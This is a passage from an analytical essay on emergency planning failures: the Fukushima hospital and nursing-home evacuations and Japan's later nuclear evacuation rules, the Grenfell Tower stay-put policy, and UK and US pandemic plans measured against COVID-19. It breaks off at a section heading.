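Futaba Hospital was less than five kilometers from the plant. On 12 March, buses took away the patients who could walk and nearly all the staff. The director, Ichiro Suzuki, stayed with about 130 patients. He recalled expecting soldiers or police at any minute, according to *GOVERNMENT PROBE*, an Asahi Shimbun article on the government inquiry's findings. Tansa's *"Evacuation complete" with 227 patients left behind during Fukushima disaster (1)* reports that 227 people were still in the hospital and its attached care home when the authorities considered the evacuation complete.

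Soldiers arrived two days later, after four patients had died. They took 132 people out on 14 March, and some spent about ten hours on a bus that had to go around the evacuation zone. According to Tansa's *Abandoned at Futaba Hospital*, a later party had 35 patients still to move but too little fuel and only four ambulances, with room for 16 people in total. The unit went back to its base and returned with seven ambulances, a large bus and two minibuses. In all, 19 patients died during the five-day evacuation.

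NAIIC found that at least 60 patients and care-home residents evacuated from within 20 kilometers of the plant had died by the end of March. They died from cold, dehydration, interrupted treatment and the journey, not from radiation.

Many more died later. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) followed 715 people who had lived in five nursing homes in Minamisoma. After the evacuation, residents died at about 2.7 times the earlier rate. Of the 328 who were evacuated, 75 had died by the end of 2011, according to *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi*. The increase in mortality varied greatly between homes, and one home had no clear increase. The distance traveled made little difference, which suggests that preparation and care along the way mattered more.

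According to *Emergency hospital evacuation from a hospital within 5 km radius of Fukushima*, hospitals between 20 and 30 kilometers from the plant had several more days to prepare than those closer to it, and no deaths were reported among the patients the military moved. The homes in the same area, which evacuated without an order, had higher death rates.

A 2015 analysis, *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, examined whether people in nursing homes would have been better off staying. It compared the options at three homes with 191 residents and 184 staff by adding up the days of life that would be lost under each.

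| Option | Days of life lost, all people together |
|---|---|
| Leave quickly, on 22 March, as they did | 11,000 |
| Prepare, and leave on 20 June | 27 |
| Stay, with a dose of 20 millisieverts each | 1,100 |
| Stay, with a dose of 100 millisieverts each | 5,800 |

The hurried evacuation shortened the residents' lives by about 58 days each on average, nearly twice the total time lost from a radiation dose five times the annual level at which the government ordered people out. The estimate assumes that the homes could have kept running. In March 2011 some suppliers refused to drive into the area, so a home that stayed open would have needed its own stocks and staff willing to remain. The same figures would not justify staying at Futaba Hospital, which was much closer to the reactors and had lost most of its staff.

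### What worked at the plant

The 2007 earthquake in Niigata jammed the door of the emergency room at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, so the company put up an earthquake-resistant building at each of its nuclear plants, with its own generator and filtered air. The one at Fukushima Daiichi was finished in July 2010, eight months before the tsunami. Hundreds of workers lived in it and directed the response from there, and TEPCO's president later told NAIIC that he shuddered to think what would have happened without it. The fire engines that workers used to pump seawater into the reactors were also there because the 2007 earthquake had started a fire.

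The building and the fire engines were ordinary purchases that did not require anyone to predict a 14-meter wave. The off-site center failed in the same disaster because it lacked the filters and communications equipment that TEPCO had installed in its own building.

### Would any plan have failed?

Most seismologists told the government inquiry that they had thought a magnitude 9 earthquake like that of 2011 unlikely off northeastern Japan, and that nobody had foreseen two kinds of tsunami arriving together. A government panel had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench there, but another panel left this possibility out of its disaster planning because the Fukushima coast had no record of one. TEPCO estimated the chance of a wave higher than the plant's defenses at about one in 10,000 a year.

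Japanese courts have largely accepted this defense of the government. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, reasoning that a sea wall built to match the forecasts of the time would probably not have stopped the tsunami. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, because it was not convinced that they could have foreseen the danger. Zhang's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court also cleared the state and told TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen of the 2.9 billion yen claimed. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports that another 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO in August and dropped their claims against the government.

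The argument is strongest about the sea wall, but it is incomplete even there. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used the 2002 warning to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 meters at the site, and the company's managers asked for more study instead of building anything.

It is weaker about the meltdowns. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States required its plants to keep equipment and procedures for cooling a reactor after losing a large part of the site. NISA officials heard about this in 2006 and 2008, though the Americans refused to give them the text. The NISA official responsible for severe-accident preparation told the government inquiry that his agency had never thought of bringing in equipment from outside. Nils Diaz, a former head of the American regulator, said in 2011 that such measures would have made the accident less severe. He had an interest in saying so, but NISA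 officials had already heard of the measures, which did not depend on predicting the height of a tsunami.

Other plants survived the same earthquake. Onagawa was closer to the epicenter but stood on higher ground. At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometers south of Daiichi, one power line still worked, and about 200 workers laid nine kilometers of cable by hand to connect it to the cooling pumps. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), a private ten-year review, treats both plants as successes of information sharing and logistics. Both were also lucky to have some power. Good logistics might not have been enough at Daiichi, which had no power from outside.

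The size of the tsunami is weakest as an excuse for the failures in the evacuation. Even without expecting an unusually large wave, officials could have foreseen that a hospital five kilometers from a reactor would need ambulances, a destination and doctors on the bus. The earthquake did make the evacuation harder by breaking roads and telephone lines, and soldiers were busy searching for thousands of people along the coast. The courts were deciding whether the state could have prevented the accident, so their rulings do not settle whether it had prepared people for one.

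### Five and thirty kilometers

Japan adopted the IAEA's two zones after the accident. People within about 5 kilometers of a plant now leave when its condition becomes serious enough, before any release. Those between 5 and 30 kilometers away first go indoors, then leave if measured radiation there is high. Frail people near a plant can wait in buildings with filtered air until they can be moved safely. The government stopped relying on SPEEDI for these decisions. According to a comparison published by Gifu Prefecture, off-site centers must now be 5 to 30 kilometers from the plant and have radiation protection, with several alternative sites more than 30 kilometers away in different directions.

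All of these changes address failures in 2011. But the new regulator does not approve evacuation plans as a condition of running a reactor. The American regulator has done so since 1980, which is how a county could delay the Shoreham plant. In Japan, prefectures and towns write the plans with help from the national government.

The Mito District Court partly filled this gap on 18 March 2021, when it ordered the operator of Tokai No. 2, a reactor northeast of Tokyo, not to run it. About 940,000 people lived within 30 kilometers, nearly as many as drove out of southeast Louisiana before Katrina, and only 5 of the 14 municipalities in that area had finished their evacuation plans. The judges held that residents were in danger because nobody had a workable way to move them. They did not find the reactor's earthquake protection inadequate. The operator appealed. Other judges have been less demanding,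 and in November 2024 the Sendai High Court rejected a similar case about the evacuation plan for the Onagawa nuclear plant.

The Mito ruling is an exception to Clarke's claim that authorities accept plans without proof that they work, though it came from judges and after a disaster. It also put pressure on the towns to finish their plans, but finishing them does not mean the towns can carry them out.

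### Noto

On 1 January 2024 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula on the Sea of Japan. The local nuclear plant, Shika, had been idle since 2011 and caused no emergency, but the earthquake tested the escape routes. Damage closed 7 of the 11 main roads that the prefecture had chosen for a nuclear evacuation, and landslides isolated whole villages. The earthquake also damaged several filtered shelters, and some radiation monitors stopped sending data.

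The earthquake also destroyed many of the houses where people would have sheltered instead of evacuating. Under the guidance, people who lose their homes go to a public shelter, but in Noto many shelters were crowded and had no running water. Utilities had planned another plant at Suzu, near the epicenter, but gave up in 2003 after long local opposition.

The regulator decided that its zones were still sound and revised its guidance on staying indoors. The new guidance treats three days as a reasonable first period and allows people to go out briefly for necessities. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力災害対策指針の改正案に対する意見公募の結果について* (2025) answers 103 public comments on the draft. Three days is a sensible limit for a household with enough supplies, and the change shows that the regulator had learned from the weeks people spent indoors in 2011. But it does little for people whose homes are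 too damaged to shelter in, a problem that was the more obvious lesson of the Noto earthquake.

### Restarts

In January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata, its first restart since the accident. In November it postponed the restart of a second reactor there because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). Another utility, Chubu Electric, has withdrawn its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after an investigation by outside lawyers (Japan Today, *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*).

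About 420,000 people live within 30 kilometers of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The national government has agreed to pay for better escape roads, the kind of capability that earlier plans lacked, but they take years to build and the reactor started first. Niigata rehearsed a snow scenario in 2010 to avoid mentioning earthquakes, but snow is a serious hazard too. In December 2022 it trapped hundreds of vehicles on the main highway near the plant for more than a day.

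The national government still rehearses every year. On 7 November 2026 it held a drill for an accident at the Tomari plant on the northern island of Hokkaido, according to *Japan Holds Nuclear Disaster Drill Simulating Tomari Plant Accident* (2026). The two-zone plan depends, as LILCO's did, on people farther from the plant staying indoors while their neighbors nearer to it drive past. No drill can show whether the hundreds of thousands of people between 5 and 30 kilometers away would do so, and many of them remember 2011. In May 2026 more than 22,600 people from Fukushima were still living away from home, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

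## The stay-put policy and the Grenfell Tower fire, 2009 to 2026

Under Japan's nuclear plans, people closest to a damaged reactor should leave, while those some distance away should stay indoors. British fire services give similar advice, called "stay put", to people in blocks of flats. When a fire starts in one flat, residents of the others should stay at home unless heat, smoke or flames reach them.

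On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 25-story block in west London, and killed 72 people. The London Fire Brigade did not abandon the stay-put policy until 2:47 a.m., nearly two hours after the first emergency call. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) concluded that commanders should have decided to evacuate by 1:50 a.m. at the latest.

### A stack of fire-resisting boxes

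The brigade's turntable ladders reached about the tenth floor of Grenfell Tower, less than halfway up. Because ladders cannot reach the upper floors of tall blocks, builders make each flat a separate compartment, with walls, floors, ceilings and doors that should hold back a fire until crews put it out. If the compartment holds, people in the other flats are safer at home than on a smoky staircase. Staying put also keeps the staircase clear for firefighters and anyone who must leave, which matters in a building like Grenfell that had only one.

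The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 report volume 1* traces this reasoning back to at least 1962, when a British code of practice told designers to stop assuming that everyone would have to leave during a fire. For the same reason, such blocks do not normally have a general fire alarm.

The policy had a good record. The Local Government Association's guide for landlords, *Fire safety in purpose-built blocks of flats*, noted that in most fires the residents of other flats do not need to leave. In the five years to 2009, London's control room took 728,770 emergency calls. Operators had to give "fire survival guidance", the advice meant for people trapped by a fire, in only 77 of them, and only one of the 77 involved any deaths. These figures cover every kind of building, so they do not measure stay put directly, but they explain why operators expected trapped callers to survive.

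Barbara Lane, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that stay put depended on a building's fire protection being properly installed and working, and on fire being unable to travel from flat to flat around the outside. Grenfell's original exterior was mostly concrete. Between 2012 and 2016, contractors covered it with insulation and with aluminum panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. Fire could now climb the outside and get back in at each floor, because the heat broke the windows and loosened the kitchen extractor fans. Inside, some front doors did not close by themselves and let smoke into the lobbies.

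### Lakanal House and other warnings

Fires had spread up British tower blocks before. In 1991 a fire at Knowsley Heights on Merseyside spread behind the cladding up all 11 stories without getting inside. In 1999 a fire at Garnock Court in Scotland spread from the fifth floor to the thirteenth.

London's most direct warning was the fire on 3 July 2009 at Lakanal House, a 14-story block south of the Thames. It spread from the ninth floor up three floors and down as far as the fifth, and smoke filled much of the building, including the staircase. Six people died, three of them children. Operators had told trapped callers to stay where they were, expecting crews to reach them quickly. In a 2012 internal report, the brigade asked whether some callers would have been safer trying to escape.

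The inquest ended in March 2013. The coroner made no recommendations about how the control room should handle such calls, because the brigade had already done extensive work on its policies. According to the journalist Peter Apps in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*, the coroner did raise stay put with the government, which promised that year to act. A witness later described evacuation as "something of a blind spot" at the time.

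National guidance issued in February 2014 required fire services to prepare evacuation plans in case stay put became untenable, and to train commanders to carry them out. The brigade's policy accepted that a commander might have to evacuate a block, but did not explain how.

In August 2016 a fire at Shepherd's Court, also in west London, spread up the outside of the building from the seventh floor to the eleventh. The brigade's fire-safety department prepared a slide presentation on such fires, but only a small group of engineers received it. In May 2017 the head of that department warned every London borough that the panels at Shepherd's Court had not met the building regulations. The first crews to reach Grenfell, a month later, had never seen the presentation or been trained on cladding fires.

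The brigade's database entry for Grenfell listed 20 floors instead of 25 and had no floor plans. The box for a contingency plan contained only a date, 30 October 2009.

### The night of 14 June 2017

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:54 a.m. | Behailu Kebede reports a fire in his kitchen on the fourth floor |
| 1:09 | The fire enters the cladding |
| 1:14 | Firefighters enter the kitchen |
| 1:27 | The fire reaches the roof |
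| 1:30 | A caller on the 22nd floor reports fire in a flat; 112 of the 297 people in the tower have left |
| 1:50 | The first commander hands over; 168 people have left |
| 2:35 | The control room decides to tell all callers to leave |
| 2:47 | Assistant Commissioner Andrew Roe, in command for three minutes, ends stay put |
| 8:07 | The last survivor leaves |

The brigade's rules required an operator to stay on the line with each trapped caller, but callers far outnumbered operators. Operators told some residents that the fire was still on the fourth floor when it had already reached the top, and assured others that crews would come. By 1:50 a.m. they had taken 20 calls from trapped people, five times as many as at Lakanal House. Nobody told the commander at the tower how many there were, and he did not ask.

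The Inquiry concluded that the evacuation should have been ordered between 1:30 and 1:50, when stay put had clearly failed and people could still use the staircase. In the 15 minutes before 1:30, 77 people had come down it. If people had continued to leave at that rate, about 100 more would have been out by 1:50. Only 56 more got out, and 129 people were still inside as the stairs began to fill with smoke. This comparison is only a rough guide to what an earlier order could have achieved, because the staircase had room for more people but firefighters would have needed time to reach residents.

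### Getting everyone out

The first commander, Michael Dowden, had 14 years' experience and was a watch manager, a fairly junior rank. He had gone to put out a kitchen fire. He later said that by about 1:27 he "felt helpless". Under the brigade's rules, an assistant commissioner should take over once a fire needs 16 fire engines. Dowden was still in charge about 20 minutes after he had asked for 25, and the more senior officers who had arrived did not suggest an evacuation either.

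None of them had learned how to recognize when a tower needed evacuating or how to evacuate it. The building had no alarm or loudspeakers. National guidance suggested intercoms and loudhailers, but some residents would probably not have heard a loudhailer clearly over the engines, sirens and police helicopter, and an intercom worked only if somebody could reach the entry phone and chose to answer it. The Inquiry thought Dowden could have used two better methods together. The control room could have told everyone who called to leave and rung earlier callers back, though this went against its custom, and he could have sent crews up to knock on doors. By 1:50 he had about 114 firefighters, but only ten of them had the longer-lasting breathing apparatus suited to work high in the tower.

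Andrew Walton, who briefly succeeded Dowden, considered a full evacuation practically impossible. The chance of one was shrinking, and no one left the tower between 1:49 and 2:07. But the stairs never became completely impassable, and more people escaped down them later in the night.

### The brigade's defense

Dany Cotton, the brigade's commissioner, told the Inquiry that she would not develop training for "something that simply shouldn't happen" and compared the fire to a space shuttle landing on the Shard, London's tallest building. She argued that knowing about cladding would have made no difference because nobody could have put the fire out. She also asked how commanders were supposed to get everybody out even if they had decided to.

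In *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 report published*, the firefighters' union, the FBU, called the report "very unbalanced" and thought it blamed the brigade for central government's failures. The union also objected that firefighters had faced harsh criticism before the people responsible for the building had faced serious cross-examination. Lane agreed in part. She did not think it reasonable to expect a fire brigade to make up fully for combustible cladding, especially when nobody had told it the cladding was there.

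The Inquiry accepted that the brigade might not have foreseen that every layer of protection would fail at once, but said the brigade did know about fast-moving cladding fires and the flood of calls they could cause. Commanders who understood such a fire could have considered evacuation even if they could not put it out. The brigade should have worked out an answer beforehand to Cotton's question about how to get people out.

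The Inquiry has the stronger argument, although its chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, acknowledged that he had heard no expert evidence on when the brigade should have evacuated the tower. Lane, who had defended the brigade on the cladding, was also troubled by the delay, particularly the 41 minutes between the brigade declaring a major incident and ending stay put, according to Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*.

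### Why Lakanal changed so little

In its second and final report, published on 4 September 2024, the Inquiry found that Lakanal House had "foreshadowed" Grenfell, and that the brigade had understood the lessons of the earlier fire but failed to "implement any effective response", as The Independent reported. Lawyers for BSR Team 1, a group of bereaved families and survivors, had listed six failures that Lakanal foreshadowed, including the lack of any developed method for evacuating tall residential buildings. They noted that no witness had seriously denied that these failures were preventable.

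Much of the response to Lakanal consisted of new policies, which satisfied the coroner in 2013. But operators taking calls from Grenfell still assumed that crews would reach every caller, an assumption the brigade had questioned in 2012. Crews inspecting tall buildings were also supposed to check 22 items, including how fire might spread and how people would get out, but nobody trained them to do it. Cotton, the commissioner, called many of the items "not realistic", so the policy was unlikely to change what crews did.

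### Was stay put a fantasy document?

Crews had relied on the stay-put policy in ordinary fires for half a century, and it usually worked. That experience had tested the policy, so it was not a fantasy document in Clarke's sense. But it was safe only while the building could contain a fire, and the brigade had no practiced alternative when a building could not do so.

The stay-put policy's good record was misleading, as the record of safe tanker crossings had been before the Exxon Valdez spill. Decades of contained fires in concrete towers were poor evidence of how fire would spread in one wrapped in plastic-filled panels. Residents inside their flats had little reason to think the advice had become less safe.

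Clarke's claim that reassuring plans make organizations less careful has better support here than in most of the earlier cases. The Inquiry found that stay put had become "an article of faith" in the brigade and that departing from it was almost unthinkable. Designers also left out building-wide alarms because stay put was supposed to make total evacuation unnecessary. This was reasonable for ordinary fires, when an alarm might send people out of safe flats into smoke, but at Grenfell it left commanders with no reliable way to reach everyone.

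The brigade's *London Safety Plan* of March 2017 comes closer to what Clarke called a fantasy document. In it, the brigade reassured people who felt vulnerable in tall buildings that it had "effective measures in place", and mentioned plates that gave crews vital information about a building's layout. Roe told the Inquiry that such plates were not common, and at Grenfell he had no floor plans until very late in the fire.

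### The reforms in England

Stay put remains the usual advice. In Fire Safety Matters' *Fire chiefs back stay put policy* (2018), the National Fire Chiefs Council supported it for blocks "built and maintained correctly". If a building does not meet that condition, fire services can tell the owner to switch to simultaneous evacuation, in which everyone leaves at once. Buckinghamshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Living in a building with a stay put policy* tells residents that the fire chiefs' position has not changed. The advice is sensible, but it depends on someone knowing whether the walls were built and maintained correctly. The Built Environment Journal noted that fires also spread significantly at two other London buildings, Samuel Garside House in 2019 and New Providence Wharf in 2021.

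In 2019 the Inquiry recommended equipment that would let firefighters send an evacuation signal to all or part of a tall residential building. Government guidance now calls for such systems in tall new blocks of flats. They would let firefighters tell residents to leave, but would not help get them down the stairs. A government review, *Evacuation from fire in high-rise residential buildings*, found very limited evidence on which evacuation methods work best, and no studies that mentioned stay put.

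The newest rules require evacuation plans for residents who may have difficulty leaving by themselves. Ministers made *The Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025* in July 2025, and they came into force on 6 April 2026. They cover residential buildings at least 18 metres tall, among others, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Residential PEEPs*. Owners or managers must make a plan if the building is the resident's main home and the resident gives explicit consent, according to Lincolnshire County Council. The London Fire Brigade has set up secure systems to receive information about these residents.

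In 2017, Dowden needed to know which flats held people who could not manage the stairs, and he had no such information. But the Inquiry doubted that a list would have been enough, because even in hindsight it could not see how he would have brought those people down from the higher floors with so few of the longer-lasting breathing sets.

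## Influenza plans and COVID-19, 2005 to 2026

The London Fire Brigade had planned for the fires it knew, which stayed inside one flat. Health ministries similarly planned for the pandemics they knew, which were influenza. Influenza caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the worst, in 1918 and 1919, killed between 20 and 50 million people. COVID-19, which appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, comes from a different kind of virus, a coronavirus.

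In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought Britain was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. The National (2024) reported that an estimated 230,000 people in Britain had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2023.

### Why planners thought nobody could stop it

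All four nations of the United Kingdom relied on one plan, the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. Officials wrote it after the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which was very mild, and warned readers not to expect the next one to be like it. They assumed that up to half the population might fall ill and up to 2.5 percent of those people might die. Hallett calculated that this would mean 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020.

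The strategy had flaws, but it did not play down the danger. Local planners were to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. That would come to 5,000 to 7,500 deaths a day at the peak, several times the number on the worst days of COVID-19.

British planners believed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus, and that trying to would waste public health staff and money. Influenza usually causes symptoms within two or three days of infection, so tracers have very little time to find a patient's contacts before those people infect others. According to modeling the planners cited, cutting air travel to Britain by 90 percent would delay the peak by only one to two weeks, and cutting it by 99.9 percent might delay it by two months.

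Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer for the smaller cut. If cases double every three or four days, keeping out nine in ten infected travelers delays the epidemic by a little over three doublings, or about 10 to 13 days. The reasoning is sound, but the value of a delay depends on how a country uses it. Two months would have helped a good deal in a country that needed to equip laboratories and train contact tracers.

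The department planned instead to treat the sick while life went on as normally as possible. It kept stocks of antiviral drugs, which shorten influenza, and of antibiotics for the infections that often follow it. It expected a vaccine four to six months after a pandemic began. Manufacturers already made influenza vaccines every year, and they could test a prototype before a pandemic and then adapt it to the new strain.

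The preparations for influenza were poorly suited to COVID-19. The stockpiled antivirals did not work against a coronavirus, and no country had a licensed vaccine against any human coronavirus. Britain began vaccinating the public remarkably quickly, in December 2020, but this still took about twice as long as the strategy allowed.

### The American plans

The United States also prepared for influenza. In November 2005, amid alarm over bird flu, President George W. Bush announced a national influenza strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services planned for as many as 1.9 million American deaths in a pandemic as severe as that of 1918. It wanted antivirals for a quarter of the population and enough vaccine for everyone within six months of an outbreak.

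American planners were more hopeful than the British about slowing the virus. Historians and epidemiologists had found that American cities that closed schools and banned gatherings early in the 1918 pandemic generally had lower peak death rates. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised that in a severe pandemic, communities should close schools for up to 12 weeks, cancel large gatherings and ask patients' families to stay at home.

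The United States had plans for closures in 2020, but it lacked a way to find out where the virus was. The CDC designed the first test itself, and many of the kits it sent to state laboratories in February 2020 did not work properly. Federal rules slowed other laboratories that wanted to use their own tests. The virus was already widespread by the time testing became widely available, and more than 1.1 million Americans eventually died of COVID-19.

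### What Britain had not planned

| Measure | British strategy of 2011 | During COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and tracing | For the first cases only | Stopped in the community in March 2020, then rebuilt on a national scale |
| Borders | No closures or screening of arrivals | Quarantine for travelers, in hotels from 2021 |
| Public gatherings | No restrictions expected | Banned from March 2020 |
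| Schools | Generally open, with local closures early on | Closed to most pupils in March 2020 |
| Masks for the public | No stockpile | Compulsory in many indoor places from summer 2020 |
| Lockdown | Not considered | Ordered on 23 March 2020 |

The department had reasons for most of these choices. It found little evidence that banning large events would slow influenza, and thought such events might help keep up morale. It did not rule out closing schools, but wanted to avoid keeping nurses and carers at home with their children.

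Britain traced contacts and isolated patients for a few very dangerous diseases, such as Ebola, under a separate program. The program was intended for small numbers of patients and had eight specialist beds in England for airborne infections. COVID-19 spread too widely for it, and the influenza plan did not provide for contact tracing after the first weeks. Hallett could find no adequate explanation for the gap between the two.

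The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Britain stopped community testing just as the virus was beginning to spread rapidly. Under the 2011 strategy, officials were to stop looking for individual cases once the virus was spreading steadily in the community, so this decision resembled the plan. Soon afterward the government abandoned the strategy altogether. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the Inquiry that officials had improvised lockdown, with no guidelines for when to use it and no clear idea of what it would achieve.

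The Treasury had not planned for a lockdown either. George Osborne, who ran it from 2010 to 2016, said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China did it. He argued that healthy public finances mattered more than a plan, because "there's no point having a contingency plan you can't pay for". Hallett accepted that the Treasury could not have written a detailed script, but thought it could have worked out its main options in advance.

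### Exercise Cygnus

From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a national rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons, among others. Most worked from their usual offices and communicated by telephone and email. Ministers and officials held four simulated crisis meetings.

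The organizers set the exercise in the seventh week of a pandemic that could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people, with vaccine ordered but not yet delivered. This tested hospitals and mortuaries severely, but it started too late for anyone to practice keeping the virus out or containing the first outbreaks. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, Hallett found that Britain had never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns before COVID-19.

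The official account, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Some organizations arrived without plans, or with plans so new that nobody had trained to use them. The 2011 strategy referred to bodies that no longer existed. Participants also relied on unsupported assumptions about how the public would react, even when discussing mass burials and which patients to treat.

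One warning came from local officials, who doubted that social care providers could cope with a National Health Service (NHS) proposal to free beds by moving hospital patients into their care. In March and April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, according to the National Audit Office, and at first did not test all of them for the virus. Staff also brought infections in, so these discharges do not account for all the deaths that followed. But officials had heard three years earlier that this part of the plan was weak. An exercise in 2003, held after the coronavirus disease SARS reached Britain, had already pointed to the need for a care-home strategy.

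The UK government later said it had accepted and acted on all 22 of the exercise's recommendations. Officials did draft emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, as the exercise had recommended, and Parliament passed a version of it as the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. But they did not revise the 2011 strategy, although Public Health England had suggested considering a revision. Internal records from November 2018 and November 2019 mention the need for a "refresh", which Hallett found would have been minor. According to an official analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the lessons and the work that followed "do not match one-for-one".

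According to the journalist Dan Peters, the Inquiry heard that Whitehall also kept the lessons secret from local government. English councils are responsible for adult social care, so the people who most needed the warning about care homes may never have read it.

### Exercise Alice and Crimson Contagion

In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, English health officials held Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. In the scenario, three patients came into hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed protective equipment, testing, hotel quarantine and the recent outbreak in South Korea, where the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people.

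The exercise was small, but at its rate of 13 contacts per case, a larger outbreak with 5,000 new cases a day would require tracers to find 65,000 people every day. Participants did ask for a plan to increase testing capacity, one of 12 actions they agreed on.

The Department of Health never assigned these actions to anyone. Its senior official told the Inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of them. Nobody completed the briefing paper on South Korea or the comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. According to NHS Providers, the exercise report became public only in October 2021, after Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, obtained it through a freedom of information request.

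The main American exercise came much closer to the real pandemic. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion with 12 states and many federal agencies. In its scenario, travelers brought a new influenza virus back from China, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. Participants could not agree on which federal agency was in charge. They also found that American factories could not make enough masks and other supplies and that states did not know how to request them.

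The New York Times published the draft findings in March 2020, by which time all three problems had appeared in the real pandemic. American officials had only a few months to act on the results, which was enough time to settle who was in charge but not to build factories. British officials had more than three years to act on Cygnus. Like the Hurricane Pam exercise before Katrina, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion identified weaknesses fairly accurately, but governments left most of them unfixed.

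### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had 186 MERS cases in 2015, and 38 patients died. The government was heavily criticized and then spent money on the problem. According to Hallett, it added isolation beds, equipped rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and organized public and private laboratories so that testing could expand quickly. It also changed the law to let regulators approve new tests in an emergency and to give contact tracers access to telephone and bank-card records. By early February 2020 it had approved a commercial test for COVID-19.

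Taiwan had learned from SARS in 2003. It restricted travel early in 2020, quickly expanded testing, and quarantined people who might have been exposed.

By the end of 2021, Britain had recorded around 150,000 deaths from COVID-19. South Korea, with about three-quarters of Britain's population, had recorded fewer than 6,000, and Taiwan, with about a third, had recorded about 850. Deaths rose steeply in South Korea and Taiwan in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant arrived. But both had delayed most infections until people could be vaccinated, which British planners had thought impossible for influenza.

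Taiwan and South Korea had advantages that a British plan could not have copied. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. Many people in both places remembered an earlier outbreak and were willing to accept quarantine and close tracking. But the laboratories, beds and legal powers were ordinary investments, and Exercise Alice had given British officials a reason to look into them. Much of Hallett's account comes from Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018, who regretted not having studied East Asia sooner.

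### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

In October 2019 Johns Hopkins University, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using public information to answer 140 questions on topics such as laboratories, plans, health care and political risk. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth, and New Zealand, which had very few COVID-19 deaths before vaccination, was 35th. The index did not cover Taiwan.

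In an early study of wealthy countries, Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that scores on the index did not predict how well they had responded to COVID-19. Another early study, *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken and colleagues, 2020), found that countries with higher scores had reported more cases and deaths per capita.

These comparisons had two serious flaws. COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Those countries also tend to test more people and record deaths more completely. Suppose, using invented figures, that the disease kills one in 20 infected people over 75 and one in 1,000 of everyone else, and that it infects a million people in each of two countries. If 10 percent of those infected are over 75 in the first country and 2 percent in the second, the first has 5,900 deaths and the second has 1,980. If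 the second country also records only a quarter of its deaths, it reports 495. The first country then appears to have done about 12 times as badly, although neither controlled the disease better than the other.

Researchers can avoid the recording problem by using excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared each country's excess deaths with the number expected for its age structure. They found that countries with higher index scores tended to have lower mortality. The United States remained an exception, with many more deaths than expected from its score. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to lead the index, so the team had some interest in the result, but the corrections for recording and age were necessary.

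Studies with better methods still disagree somewhat about whether preparedness scores predicted outcomes. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021, also adjusting for age and unrecorded infections. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The group's measures differed from Ledesma's, which may account for some of the disagreement.

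The early studies are therefore weak evidence that preparation was useless. The later correlation is better evidence that countries with more capacity did somewhat better on average, but it cannot show that their plans were the reason. Richer countries have higher scores, but they also have better hospitals and could more easily pay people to stay at home. The index also relies on public information, so it measures what governments have published more easily than what they can do. For example, the people answering its questions did not have to check whether Britain could trace 65,000 people a day.

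### Influenza preparations that helped

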